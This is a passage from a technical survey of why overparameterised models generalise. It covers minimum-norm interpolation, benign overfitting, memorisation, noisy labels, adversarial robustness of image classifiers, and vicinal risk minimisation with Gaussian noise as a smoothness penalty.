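If many settings of the weights fit the data, the quality of the predictions depends on which one training selects. For linear models the answer is exact. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the $n$ training inputs, and let the model predict $w\cdot x$ with at least $n$ weights. Each step of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, takes one example and changes $w$ by a multiple of that example's input. If $w$ starts at zero, it always remains a weighted sum of the training inputs, $w=X^\top\alpha$. A perfect fit requires $Xw=y$. Putting the two together gives

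$$XX^\top\alpha=y,\qquad w=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y,$$

provided the inputs are linearly independent.

In a linear model, gradient descent from zero reaches the shortest weight vector $w$ that fits the training labels. Any other solution has the form $w+v$ with $Xv=0$, so $v$ is perpendicular to every training input and hence to $w$, which is a combination of those inputs. By Pythagoras, $\|w+v\|^2=\|w\|^2+\|v\|^2$. For example, take a single training input $(1,2)$ with label 5. The weights $(5,0)$ and $(1,2)$ both fit it, but gradient descent from zero can only move along $(1,2)$, so it reaches the second. For a new input $(1,0)$, the two solutions predict 5 and 1.

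The equation for $\alpha$ uses the inputs only through their dot products. Replacing the dot products with another measure of similarity, a kernel, gives a more flexible model with the same kind of exact solution. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues solved the equation for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and got a test error of 1.2% from a model that fits every training label. Passing the images through a wavelet transform first reduced the error to 0.6%. Adding a penalty on large weights improved neither result. On CIFAR-10, a kernel on raw pixels had an error of 46%. Using features from a random convolutional network reduced it to 17%, and adding a penalty reduced it further to 15%.

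A small norm cannot be the whole explanation. The wavelet transform halved the error on MNIST while the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. Norms in different feature spaces are not strictly comparable, which is part of the difficulty, because which solution has the smallest norm depends on how the images are represented.

### Noise that does no harm

MNIST has few wrong labels, but a model can fit many wrong labels and still predict well. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes a learner that returns the stored label, right or wrong, for any training input. For other inputs, it returns the majority label among training points that share the same informative feature. It memorises every wrong label, but new inputs almost never match training inputs, so it almost never returns the memorised labels. Its error exceeded the best possible by only 0.001. In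 such "benign overfitting", the model stores the wrong labels with little effect on its predictions for new inputs.

This learner has a rule written in for the purpose. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm solution does the same thing unprompted. Let the labels be a linear function of the inputs plus noise of variance $s^2$, and let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. After setting aside the $k$ directions with the most variance, define two effective ranks for the rest:

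$$r_k=\frac{\lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\dots}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{(\lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\dots)^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2+\lambda_{k+2}^2+\dots}.$$

Both equal the number of remaining directions if these all have the same variance, and are smaller if a few dominate. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a constant times $n$. Up to constants, fitting the noise then adds

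$$s^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

to the expected squared error. The first term is the ordinary price of estimating $k^*$ coefficients from $n$ examples, and the second is the price of the noise that ends up in all the other directions. A further condition keeps the true signal from being distorted: the total variance divided by $\lambda_1$ must be small compared with $n$.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten directions of variance 1 and 100,000 directions of variance 0.0001. Ignoring constants, the expression is $10/1000+1000/100000$, or 2% of the noise variance. To fit a wrong label, the solution makes tiny adjustments along the 100,000 weak directions. These add up on the training example they were made for but mostly cancel on a new input. With only 1,000 weak directions, there are too few for the adjustments to cancel well, and the extra error stays above a fixed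 fraction of $s^2$.

The conditions for benign overfitting can be demanding. For data with infinitely many directions whose variances fall as $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, Bartlett and colleagues found that overfitting is benign only if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$. It is benign for a much wider range of variance patterns when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than $n$. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) derives similar guarantees for other norms by applying uniform convergence only to interpolating solutions of low norm, which shows that this classical tool is still useful when restricted to a suitable set of solutions. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that whether overfitting is benign can differ between Gaussian and non-Gaussian data, even with the same norm.

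### A preference for simple functions

Real networks are nonlinear, but most explanations of their success assume they have a comparable preference for simple functions. For Belkin, the simplest function is the smoothest one that fits the training data, while for Wilson, simple functions are those with short descriptions.

In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn object that these accounts seek support from classical theorems that do not cover them. Those theorems connect the simplicity of a whole class of functions to a small generalisation gap, without assuming that the world is simple. The new accounts appeal instead to the simplicity of individual functions, for which the three authors know of no comparable theorem. A function with a short description in one language can also have a long one in another. Compression bounds of the kind Wilson defends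 do apply to individual models, but they are tight only if the functions that fit the data compress well under a description scheme chosen beforehand, which is an assumption about the data. Sterkenburg and co-authors consider several justifications for such an assumption but endorse none: the world might be simple, people might collect and classify data in ways that leave simple patterns in it, or the preference for simplicity might suit some domains and not others. Their objection does not dispute the measured test accuracies, but it means that a preference for simple functions only partly explains them until there is also a reason to expect simple functions to predict well.

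Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, made the assumption explicit and proved what follows from it. They considered a ReLU network of width $W$ and depth $D$ and drew its weights uniformly at random from all the settings that fit the training data, with no optimiser to steer the choice. They assumed that a much smaller network, of width $w$ and depth $d$, could produce the correct labels. The probability that the random network is wrong on a new input is then at most of order

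$$\frac{wd\,WD}{n},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and the input and output dimensions.

The proof compares the volume of weight space filled by good settings with the volume filled by bad settings that still fit the training data. The large network can compute the same function as the small one by using $w$ units in each layer and keeping the others switched off. Many of the weights attached to a switched-off unit can take any value, because they multiply zero. Good settings therefore fill a sizeable volume, which does not shrink as correctly labelled data accumulate. The volume of bad settings that fit does shrink, since a setting that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 1,000 random examples with probability $0.9^{1000}$, or about $10^{-46}$. With enough data, nearly all the settings that fit are good ones.

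With $m$ wrong labels among the $n$, the bound gains a term of order $Wdm/n$. If a fixed fraction of labels is wrong, the guaranteed error stops falling at some level above zero, which Madhow and Wang compare with the "tempered" overfitting that experimenters usually see. The bound is loose. For a network with three layers of 512 units and a small network with three layers of ten, $wdWD$ is 46,080, so 50,000 CIFAR-10 images would barely give a useful bound even before counting the hidden factors. Nobody can train a network this way, but the result is still useful because it shows that architecture alone can favour good solutions if a small network explains the data.

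Training also influences which solution a network reaches, in a way that depends on the shape of the data. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) studied two-layer ReLU networks at weight settings where gradient descent with a large step size can remain stable. Stability limits units that respond to many training points much more than units that respond to only a few. If the inputs lie on a sphere, a plane can separate any one of them from the rest, so a unit can respond to that point alone and memorise its label with little restriction from stability. This is harder if the inputs lie in a few $m$-dimensional balls, and the bound on the gap between training and test error then shrinks at a rate of about $n^{-1/(2m+4)}$. This rate is slow, since for $m=10$ a thousand times more data reduces the bound by only a quarter. The direction of the effect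 still agrees with the random-label experiments, in which networks began to fit noise images sooner than photographs.

### Rare examples

Theories of benign overfitting show that fitting every training label can be harmless, but they do not explain why anyone should do it. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang point out that, under the conditions of those theories, standard methods that do not fit every label predict just as well.

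Feldman had proposed that memorising can help prediction because, in many datasets, a large share of the examples are rare and atypical, and the training set may contain only one of each kind. For example, if there are 50,000 training photographs, and a fifth of all photographs belong to 10,000 rare kinds, each making up one photograph in 50,000, then about 37% of these kinds will appear exactly once in the training set. Together they account for some 7.4% of future photographs. If nothing else in the data predicts their labels, a learner that does not memorise has to guess, and with ten classes it will be wrong nine times in ten. Memorising the single examples would reduce its error by up to 6.6 percentage points.

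Some of those single examples will be mislabelled, and fitting them gains nothing. But the learner can't distinguish them from the useful ones, because it has no second example to compare them with. If one in ten is wrong, memorising them all still gives the right label nine times in ten. This is the best accuracy available, even though it comes with a large generalisation gap. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that memorising may reduce accuracy when the noise rate is high. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising also helps because a model can combine rare features it has memorised separately.

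A close fit can be necessary even without rare kinds. Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, analysed linear regression with $\gamma$ times as many weights as examples and uncorrelated inputs. They found that the best predictions require a mean squared training error of no more than about

$$\frac{s^4}{s^2+1-1/\gamma},$$

where $s^2$ is again the noise variance and the true weights have length about 1. For $\gamma=2$ and $s^2=0.01$, this is 0.0002, a fiftieth of the noise. A model that stops fitting at the noise level, as common sense would recommend, predicts worse. Exact interpolation is slightly too much: it costs about 0.0004 more than the best choice, which includes a small penalty on the weights. That is a tiny loss when the total error is around 0.5, as it is here because 1,000 examples cannot pin down 2,000 weights.

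### Noisy labels in few dimensions

Interpolation does lasting damage in an example from *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), by von Luxburg and Schölkopf. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each has the label 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise. The best classifier always answers 1 and has an error of 10%. The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new input the label of the closest training point, so it fits the training set perfectly. It is wrong when exactly one of the two labels, the neighbour's or the new input's, is −1:

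$$0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1=0.18.$$

More data doesn't help, because a tenth of the neighbours will still have wrong labels. A vote among the nearest 100 points removes nearly all of the excess error because it no longer fits the wrong labels.

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* compares the nearest-neighbour rule with a learner that uses its stored labels only on training inputs. Both stored the same amount of noise, but the nearest-neighbour rule's excess error stayed near 0.12, compared with 0.001 for the other learner. The two differ only in how far each stored label influences the predictions around it.

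The influence of noisy labels is harder to confine in low dimensions. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) studies smooth functions that fit noisy data in a fixed number of dimensions, and finds that fitting the noise still harms prediction. It also notes that nearly all proofs of benign overfitting in neural networks require many more dimensions than data points. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 50,000 images with 2,352 pixel values each, so those proofs do not cover them, at least if each pixel value counts as a dimension.

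Cheng and colleagues raise the possibility that results on such benchmarks are good because the data contain little noise to overfit. They note that the makers of crowdsourced datasets often leave out images on which annotators disagree. In the limit of many examples, even the nearest-neighbour rule has at most twice the lowest possible error, so with 1% of labels wrong its error would be only about one percentage point above the minimum.

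Networks predict worse after fitting labels that experimenters have deliberately randomised. Hongyi Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 with half of the labels randomised, and found that its test error fell to 18.8% and then rose to 44.6% as it fitted the wrong labels. This result is the clearest support for the third premise, but the mixup paper applies that premise to ordinary training sets, which are much less noisy.

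### What survives inside the network

The harm may come mostly from how the network converts its hidden-layer outputs into a prediction. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained networks on partly random labels. For each class, they took a hidden layer's outputs for all training images with that label, including the many that were mislabelled, and found the directions in which those outputs varied most. They then assigned each new image to the class whose directions made the smallest angle with that image's output. They built this probe without access to the true labels.

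On MNIST with 80% of the labels redrawn at random, which changes about 72% of all labels, the network classified 34% of test images correctly, while the probe reached over 80% on the later layers. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the network classified 25% correctly and the probe about 75% on one layer. The probe was more accurate than the network on at least one layer for every network and every level of partial corruption, except for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% corruption.

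Averaging is probably part of the explanation. With ten classes and 80% corruption, about 28% of the images labelled "3" really are threes, and each other digit makes up only 8%. A probe that summarises thousands of images can detect that threes are the largest group, whereas the network's own output has to match each image's label separately.

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, followed the probe's accuracy through training. In most networks it rose with the network's own accuracy, peaked early, and then fell much less than the network's. They improved many of the networks without further training by replacing the final layer's weights with weights from a linear version of the probe. But the probe also did better than chance on untrained networks, and in some early layers of ResNet-18 it even beat the trained network's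 best accuracy. Some of what the probe recovers therefore comes from the images rather than from the network's training.

### Adversarial examples

The mixup paper's evidence for bad behaviour is vulnerability to adversarial attacks. An attacker with full access to a network can compute how the loss changes with each pixel and shift every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it. Hongyi Zhang and colleagues compared ImageNet networks trained by ERM with one trained by mixup, attacking them with either one step or ten smaller ones. They limited the change in each pixel value to 4, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

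| Attack | Error with ERM (%) | Error with mixup (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One step, computed on the network itself | 90.7 | 75.2 |
| Ten steps, computed on the network itself | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| One step, computed on another ERM network | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| Ten steps, computed on another ERM network | 57.3 | 40.9 |

Mixup helped against the single-step attack and against attacks computed on another network. It made almost no difference against ten-step attacks computed on the network itself. The right class was missing from the network's top five guesses 95.8% of the time with mixup, slightly worse than 93.4% with ERM. Mixup made the network's output change more gradually between training examples, so one step in a straight line has less effect. An attacker who recalculated the direction at each step could still find harmful images.

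Even if mixup had stopped every attack, the experiment would not have shown that memorising causes fragility, because mixup directly changes a network's behaviour between examples and the experiment did not measure how much any of the ImageNet networks had memorised. The attacks borrowed from another network also fit the claim poorly. Images built to fool one ERM network fooled a second one more than half the time, so the two shared many weaknesses. By contrast, Attri and Guth's networks, which had memorised the same random labels from different starting weights, gave different predictions on unseen images.

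Memorising training labels does not by itself make a model fragile to small input changes. The nearest-neighbour rule fits any labels, yet its prediction for a training photograph changes only if the photograph is moved at least halfway to the nearest one with a different label. A model can also be fragile without memorising. In a linear model, shifting every input value by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction changes the output by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, which can be large when an image has 150,000 values, regardless of how the model learned its weights.

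The claim is more plausible when some labels are wrong. In von Luxburg and Schölkopf's example, each mislabelled training point creates a small pocket of wrong answers around itself. With 1,000 training points there are about 100 pockets, and a typical new input lies roughly 0.005 from the middle of the nearest one. With 100,000 points the distance is 0.00005. The average error stays at 18%, but an attacker can cause a wrong answer with smaller and smaller changes to the input. A model whose pockets are too narrow to affect its average error could have the same weakness, so overfitting that does no harm on ordinary test images may still leave the model vulnerable to attack.

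## Vicinal risk and how it differs from empirical risk

Vicinal risk minimisation (VRM) includes a model's errors near the training inputs, which the empirical risk leaves out. It replaces the point mass at each training example with a distribution of artificial examples around the real one, called a vicinity distribution, and averages the loss over all of them.

### Averaging the loss over a neighbourhood

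Let $\nu(\tilde x,\tilde y\mid x_i,y_i)$ be the vicinity distribution of the $i$-th training example, where $\tilde x$ and $\tilde y$ are an artificial input and its label. The new estimate of $P$ is the average of the $n$ vicinity distributions, and the vicinal risk is the average loss over that estimate:

$$P_\nu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nu(\cdot\mid x_i,y_i),\qquad R_\nu(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\int\ell(f(\tilde x),\tilde y)\,d\nu(\tilde x,\tilde y\mid x_i,y_i).$$

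If every vicinity is a point mass, the vicinal risk equals the empirical risk. The definition has hardly changed since 2000. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), a paper on training one network to imitate another, still introduces the two risks together in this form.

The standard example is the Gaussian vicinity, which adds noise to the input and keeps the label. Each coordinate of $x_i$ receives independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise scale:

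$$R_\nu(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\ell(f(x_i+\varepsilon),y_i)\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

The inputs then follow a Parzen-window estimate, made by placing a smooth bump on each data point and averaging the bumps. *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (2026) uses noisy inputs with unchanged labels outside neural networks, in a program that searches for formulas.

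A lookup table that stores the training labels and answers "cat" for every other input has an empirical risk of 0. If half the training photographs show dogs, its vicinal risk is 0.5 for any positive $\sigma$, because it answers "cat" for every noisy copy of a photograph.

Vicinal risk averages the losses on the noisy copies, rather than taking the loss of the average prediction. Suppose a network gives the right label a probability of 0.99 on half the copies of a photograph and 0.01 on the other half. The average probability is 0.5, which has a logarithmic loss of 0.69, whereas the average of the separate losses is 2.31. In *Towards Robust Waveform-Based Acoustic Models*, Oglic, Cvetkovic and colleagues (2021) point out that with the logarithmic loss, the vicinal risk is never smaller than the loss of the averaged prediction. They expect vicinal risk to favour functions that are smooth around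 the training points.

### Smoothing the data is smoothing the loss

Chapelle and colleagues observed that blurring the training data has the same effect as blurring the loss function. The proof takes one substitution. With $g_\sigma$ as the density of the noise, the vicinal risk for noisy inputs is

$$R_\nu(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\int\ell(f(\tilde x),y_i)\,g_\sigma(\tilde x-x_i)\,d\tilde x.$$

Put $\tilde x=x_i+\varepsilon$ in each integral:

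$$R_\nu(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_\sigma(f;x_i,y_i),\qquad \ell_\sigma(f;x,y)=\int\ell(f(x+\varepsilon),y)\,g_\sigma(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon.$$

The first line applies the ordinary loss to smoothed data, and the second applies a smoothed loss to the original data. Because $g_\sigma$ is symmetric, $\ell_\sigma$ is the convolution of the loss with the noise density, which is a moving average of the loss with weights $g_\sigma$.

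If a classifier on the line answers 1 above a threshold and −1 below it, its 0-1 loss on an example labelled 1 is 1 below the threshold and 0 above it. Averaging this loss over Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.5$ added to the example makes the loss fall gradually instead of in a single step. An example 0.1 above the threshold then has a loss of 0.42, and one a full unit above it has a loss of 0.023. A correctly classified example therefore has a low loss only if it is far enough from the threshold.

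VRM is therefore ERM with a different loss. The smoothed loss at $x_i$ depends on what the model does all around $x_i$, so the premise that the risk depends on only $n$ points no longer holds. But VRM still uses the same $n$ labels, so if a photograph is mislabelled, a hundred noisy copies of it are mislabelled too. VRM adds only the assumption that inputs near $x_i$ have the label $y_i$.

The theory of VRM reflects this. Chao Zhang, Hsieh and Tao (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle*, split the worst difference between expected and vicinal risk into two parts. With $R^\sigma(f)$ for the average of the smoothed loss over the true distribution $P$,

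$$\sup_f\,[R(f)-R_\nu(f)]\le\sup_f\,[R(f)-R^\sigma(f)]+\sup_f\,[R^\sigma(f)-R_\nu(f)].$$

The last term is the usual sampling error of ERM for $n$ examples, with the smoothed loss. The term before it is the error that the assumption introduces. It does not depend on $n$, so for a fixed $\sigma$ more data will not reduce it.

### No noise and vanishing noise

Letting $\sigma$ shrink towards zero does not give the same result as setting it to zero, which gives ERM. Two training points are enough to show this. Suppose one is at −1 with label −1, the other is at +1 with label +1, and we classify with a threshold $t$. Every threshold between the points has zero empirical risk, so 0 and 0.8 are equally good under ERM.

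With noise, a copy of the left point is wrong if it lands above $t$, and a copy of the right point is wrong if it lands below. Writing $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$, the vicinal error is

$$\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1+t}{\sigma}\right)+\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1-t}{\sigma}\right).$$

At $\sigma=0.5$, the vicinal risk is about 2.3% for a threshold at 0 and about 17% for one at 0.8. At $\sigma=0.1$ the risks are tiny, but a threshold at 0.1 still has over 7,000 times the risk of a threshold at 0. The best threshold is 0 for every positive $\sigma$, so it is also 0 in the limit as $\sigma \to 0$. The thresholds tie only if $\sigma$ is set to zero before minimising.

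Adding a third point at 1.5 with label +1 moves the best threshold to about −0.2 when $\sigma=1$, because the two points on the right together push it left. When $\sigma=0.5$, the best threshold is about −0.01. As the noise vanishes, the threshold returns to 0, halfway between the nearest points of the two classes, so the third point has no effect in the limit.

The same happens in any number of dimensions. Take a linear classifier with weights $w$ of length 1 and an offset $b$, and let $m_i=y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)$ be the distance of example $i$ from the boundary, negative if the example is on the wrong side. Only the component of the noise along $w$ can move a copy across the boundary, and that component is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The vicinal error is therefore the average of $\Phi(-m_i/\sigma)$. At $\sigma=0.1$, an example at distance 0.5 contributes about $3\times10^{-7}$ to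 the sum and one at distance 1 about $8\times10^{-24}$, so the closest examples account for nearly all of it. Minimising the sum then amounts to making the smallest distance as large as possible, which is the criterion for a hard-margin support vector machine. Chapelle and colleagues credit Tong and Koller with the proof that, for separable examples, the VRM boundary tends to that of the support vector machine as $\sigma$ goes to 0.

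They also noticed that dividing $w$ and $b$ by $\sigma$ removes the noise scale from the formula and leaves a constraint that the weights have length $1/\sigma$. Apart from a slight difference in the curve's shape, this is a logistic classifier with a fixed weight length, where longer weights correspond to less noise. They therefore suggest starting gradient descent with small weights, letting them grow slowly, and stopping early instead of choosing a $\sigma$.

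That recipe makes the support vector limit less specific to VRM than it looks. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the plain logistic loss, with no noise or penalty, also turns towards the maximum-margin direction, while the weights grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. Convergence is so slow that going from a thousand steps to a million only about halves the remaining distance. The theorem covers boundaries through the origin, and adding an offset in the usual way gives a slightly different boundary. Still, 0 and 0.8 scored equally under ERM in the two-point example partly because of the 0-1 loss, and they need not do so with another loss and an ordinary optimiser.

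### The integral, fixed copies and fresh noise

"Training with noise" can mean three procedures, which differ most when the model is large.

One way to minimise vicinal risk is to minimise the exact integral. This is possible for the linear classifier above and for linear regression with squared loss, where Gaussian noise gives ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the squared length of the weights). Nobody can compute the integral for a deep network. Oglic and colleagues call it intractable and instead average the loss over a few random samples for each example. Hongyi Zhang and colleagues likewise define an "empirical vicinal risk", the average loss over $m$ artificial examples drawn from the vicinities.

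If we draw the $m$ examples once and keep them, the procedure is ERM on a larger training set, so the argument against ERM still applies. Ten noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image make 500,000 distinct inputs, and the two-layer construction, which needs $2n+d$ weights, can fit any labels on them with about a million.

Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, calculated how a fixed set of noisy copies changes the size at which a network starts to fit every label. They studied a two-layer network with a random, frozen first layer, training only the output weights, and used simulated data with a tenth of the labels flipped. Without noise, the network starts to fit every label when it has about as many output weights as there are examples. With $\ell$ noisy copies of each example, it needs $\ell$ times as many. Noise lowered the test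 error for networks below the new threshold. The noise becomes equivalent to a fixed penalty on the weights only as the number of copies goes to infinity, though 180 copies came close in their simulations. The formulas rest on a conjecture that they checked numerically but did not prove.

Fixed copies also fail to secure the wide margin that the exact integral produces. Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, asked what margin is guaranteed for every linear classifier that separates both the training points and their copies. In $d$ dimensions, fewer than $d+1$ added points guarantee none at all. If $N$ copies are made by moving training points a distance $r$ in random directions, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the guaranteed margin is at most

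$$r\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N+2\ln(1/\delta)}{d}}.$$

For inputs with 2,352 values, a million copies and $\delta=0.01$, this is an eighth of $r$. Guaranteeing half of $r$ would take more than $10^{125}$ copies, because in high dimensions a random step is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so hardly any copies move straight towards the boundary. Larger steps help, but steps that are too large mix the classes. Rajput and colleagues show that with a well-chosen $r$ the number of copies needed grows only polynomially. These results all concern the worst classifier that fits, and training may well find a better one.

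The remaining procedure draws fresh noise at every step. The new noise is independent of the current weights, so on average each step follows the gradient of the exact vicinal risk. Over 200 passes through CIFAR-10, the network trains on ten million different noisy images, although each image's original label is used 200 times. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) describes fresh transformations in each pass as the usual practice.

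*On gradient descent training under data augmentation with on-line noisy copies* (Hagiwara, 2022) compared two kinds of noise in linear regression: fresh noise, redrawn during training, and fixed noise, drawn once. Training with fresh noise followed almost the same course as training with a penalty on large weights. With fixed noise, the weights gradually became correlated with the particular noise drawn. With 20 examples, the two kinds of noise had similar regularising effects when the model had 15 weights, but not when it had 100, because the larger model overfitted the fixed noise.

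Fixed copies can help real networks. In an experiment in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, one training set combined 30,000 CIFAR-10 images with a single fixed, altered copy of 20,000 of them. An altered copy improved test accuracy nearly as much as a new image. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, trained networks on up to about 200,000 similar images with a varied set of random distortions. With 50,000 images, applying fresh distortions throughout training helped about as much as adding 100,000 images, and a few fixed versions of each image gave most of that benefit. Replacing each image with a single distorted version made the network worse. These changes included crops and flips. The assumption that they preserve the label is mostly true and is not already built into the network, so adding it can help as much as adding new observations.

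### Low capacity or a good density estimate

Chapelle and colleagues claimed that a good density estimate can make up for unlimited capacity. They also argued that low capacity can make up for a poor estimate, as shown by the success of ERM, which uses point masses as its density estimate.

A short calculation supports the claim about good estimates. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and that $P_\nu$ and $P$ never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in the probability they give to any event. Then $R_\nu(f)$ and $R(f)$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every function $f$, and the function with the lowest vicinal risk has an expected risk within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible. These bounds do not depend on the capacity of the function class. In the limiting case where the class contains all functions, VRM with Gaussian noise gives the Parzen-window classifier. The same argument doesn't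 work for ERM if the inputs vary continuously, because the empirical distribution gives probability 1 to the training points and $P$ gives them probability 0.

Adding Gaussian noise to photographs hardly helps by this measure. Photographs drawn from $P_\nu$ nearly always contain visible static, which is rare under $P$, so $\varepsilon$ is close to 1. Chapelle and co-authors asked only for closeness in "an adequate metric", which they did not specify, so a weaker condition might be enough. But someone who trains an overparameterised network on noisy photographs has neither of the two guarantees, much as under ERM.

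Chao Zhang and colleagues read their bounds as support for both halves of the claim. They assume the functions are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their slopes have a fixed limit, and prove that the complexity of the original class limits that of the smoothed class. This is reassuring when the original class is small, but it can't explain why smoothing would help a class that can fit any labels, because the bound on the smoothed class depends on the complexity of the original.

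### The experiments of 2000

Chapelle and colleagues tested VRM on two real data sets. The Wisconsin breast-cancer data had 589 cases with 30 measurements each, and they averaged the results over 100 runs. The MNIST task was to tell ones from all other digits, with equal numbers of each and 10,000 test images. They compared a single noise scale for all examples with an adaptive one that was wider where the training points were sparse. For the cancer data, the adaptive scale was proportional to the average distance to the five nearest training cases.

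| Data | Training examples | Hard-margin SVM error (%) | Soft-margin SVM error (%) | VRM error, fixed σ (%) | VRM error, adaptive σ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | 11.3 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 9.6 |
| Breast cancer | 20 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Breast cancer | 40 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Breast cancer | 80 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| MNIST, ones or not | 500 | 3.34 | – | 2.79 | 2.54 |
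| MNIST, ones or not | 1,000 | 3.11 | – | 2.47 | 2.27 |
| MNIST, ones or not | 2,000 | 2.94 | – | 2.08 | 1.96 |

VRM had the lowest error in every row, and the adaptive scale always beat the fixed one. But the hard-margin machine is the limit of VRM as the noise vanishes, so comparing the two mainly shows that some smoothing is better than almost none. The soft-margin machine, which tolerates a few training errors in exchange for a wider margin, is a fairer comparison. VRM beat it by 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points with a fixed scale. With the adaptive scale, the advantage was 1.5 points for 10 cases and 0.3 for 80. There was no soft-margin result for MNIST.

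The MNIST classifier was also trained only on the original images, without added noise. It was a single sigmoid unit, trained with early stopping instead of a chosen $\sigma$. The adaptive version used a different slope for each example. By the convolution identity, this approximates VRM, but it is also an ordinary way to regularise a linear model.

All the classifiers were linear, so the results provide no evidence about overparameterised networks. A linear classifier with 30 inputs can fit almost any labels on 10 or 20 cases, but its single flat boundary cannot enclose a small region around one mislabelled case the way a large network's boundary can.

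A third experiment added real observations in the form of unlabelled inputs. The data came from two normal distributions on a line, centred at −1.6 and 1.6 with variance 1, and the training set had 20 labelled and 100 unlabelled points. The reported error fell from 5.0% to 4.3% when VRM also used the unlabelled points. Both figures are below 5.5%, the lowest error any classifier can achieve on this problem as described, so either the description or the numbers must be wrong.

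## Small Gaussian noise as a penalty on steep functions

If a function is steep at a training input, a small shift in that input changes the output a lot. Gaussian noise on the inputs therefore raises the average loss more for steep functions than for flat ones. With squared loss, we can calculate the increase exactly for linear models and approximately for others.

### Linear models and ridge regression

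Let $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, and write $r_i=f(x_i)-y_i$ for the residual, the amount by which the prediction misses the label. Noise $\varepsilon$ on the input changes the output by $w\cdot\varepsilon$, so the average squared loss over the noisy copies of one example is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_i+w\cdot\varepsilon)^2\big]=r_i^2+2r_i\,\mathbb{E}[w\cdot\varepsilon]+\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot\varepsilon)^2\big]=r_i^2+\sigma^2\|w\|^2.$$

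The middle term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. The last one equals $\sigma^2\|w\|^2$ because the coordinates of the noise are independent, each with variance $\sigma^2$. Averaging over the training set gives

$$R_\nu(f)=R_\delta(f)+\sigma^2\|w\|^2.$$

This is the objective of ridge regression, as Chapelle and colleagues pointed out. The equivalence holds for every noise scale, and the offset $b$ is not penalised.

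In the earlier example with the single training input $(1,2)$, label 5 and no offset, the best weight vector under noise is $(1,2)$ multiplied by $5/(5+\sigma^2)$. At $\sigma=1$ the model predicts 4.17 on the training input instead of 5. As $\sigma$ goes to 0, the solution approaches $(1,2)$, which gradient descent from zero reaches without noise.

*The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (Lin, Kaushik and colleagues, 2022) describes the effect of the noise as a constant shift in the spectrum of the data. If the training inputs have variance $\lambda$ along a principal direction, ridge regression replaces it with $\lambda+\sigma^2$, which multiplies the fitted coefficient by $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$. Coefficients hardly change along directions in which the data vary a lot, but shrink along weak ones. In the earlier example of benign overfitting, with 1,000 examples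 and 100,000 weak directions, the model fits wrong labels along directions in which the training inputs have a variance of about 0.01. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ roughly doubles that variance, so the linear model memorises only about half of each label's error.

### The second-order penalty

For a general smooth function, expand the output around the training input:

$$f(x+\varepsilon)\approx f(x)+\varepsilon\cdot\nabla f(x)+\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon,$$

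where $\nabla f$ is the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. Subtracting the label, squaring and averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big]=r^2+\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2+\sigma^2\,r\,\Delta f(x)+O(\sigma^4).$$

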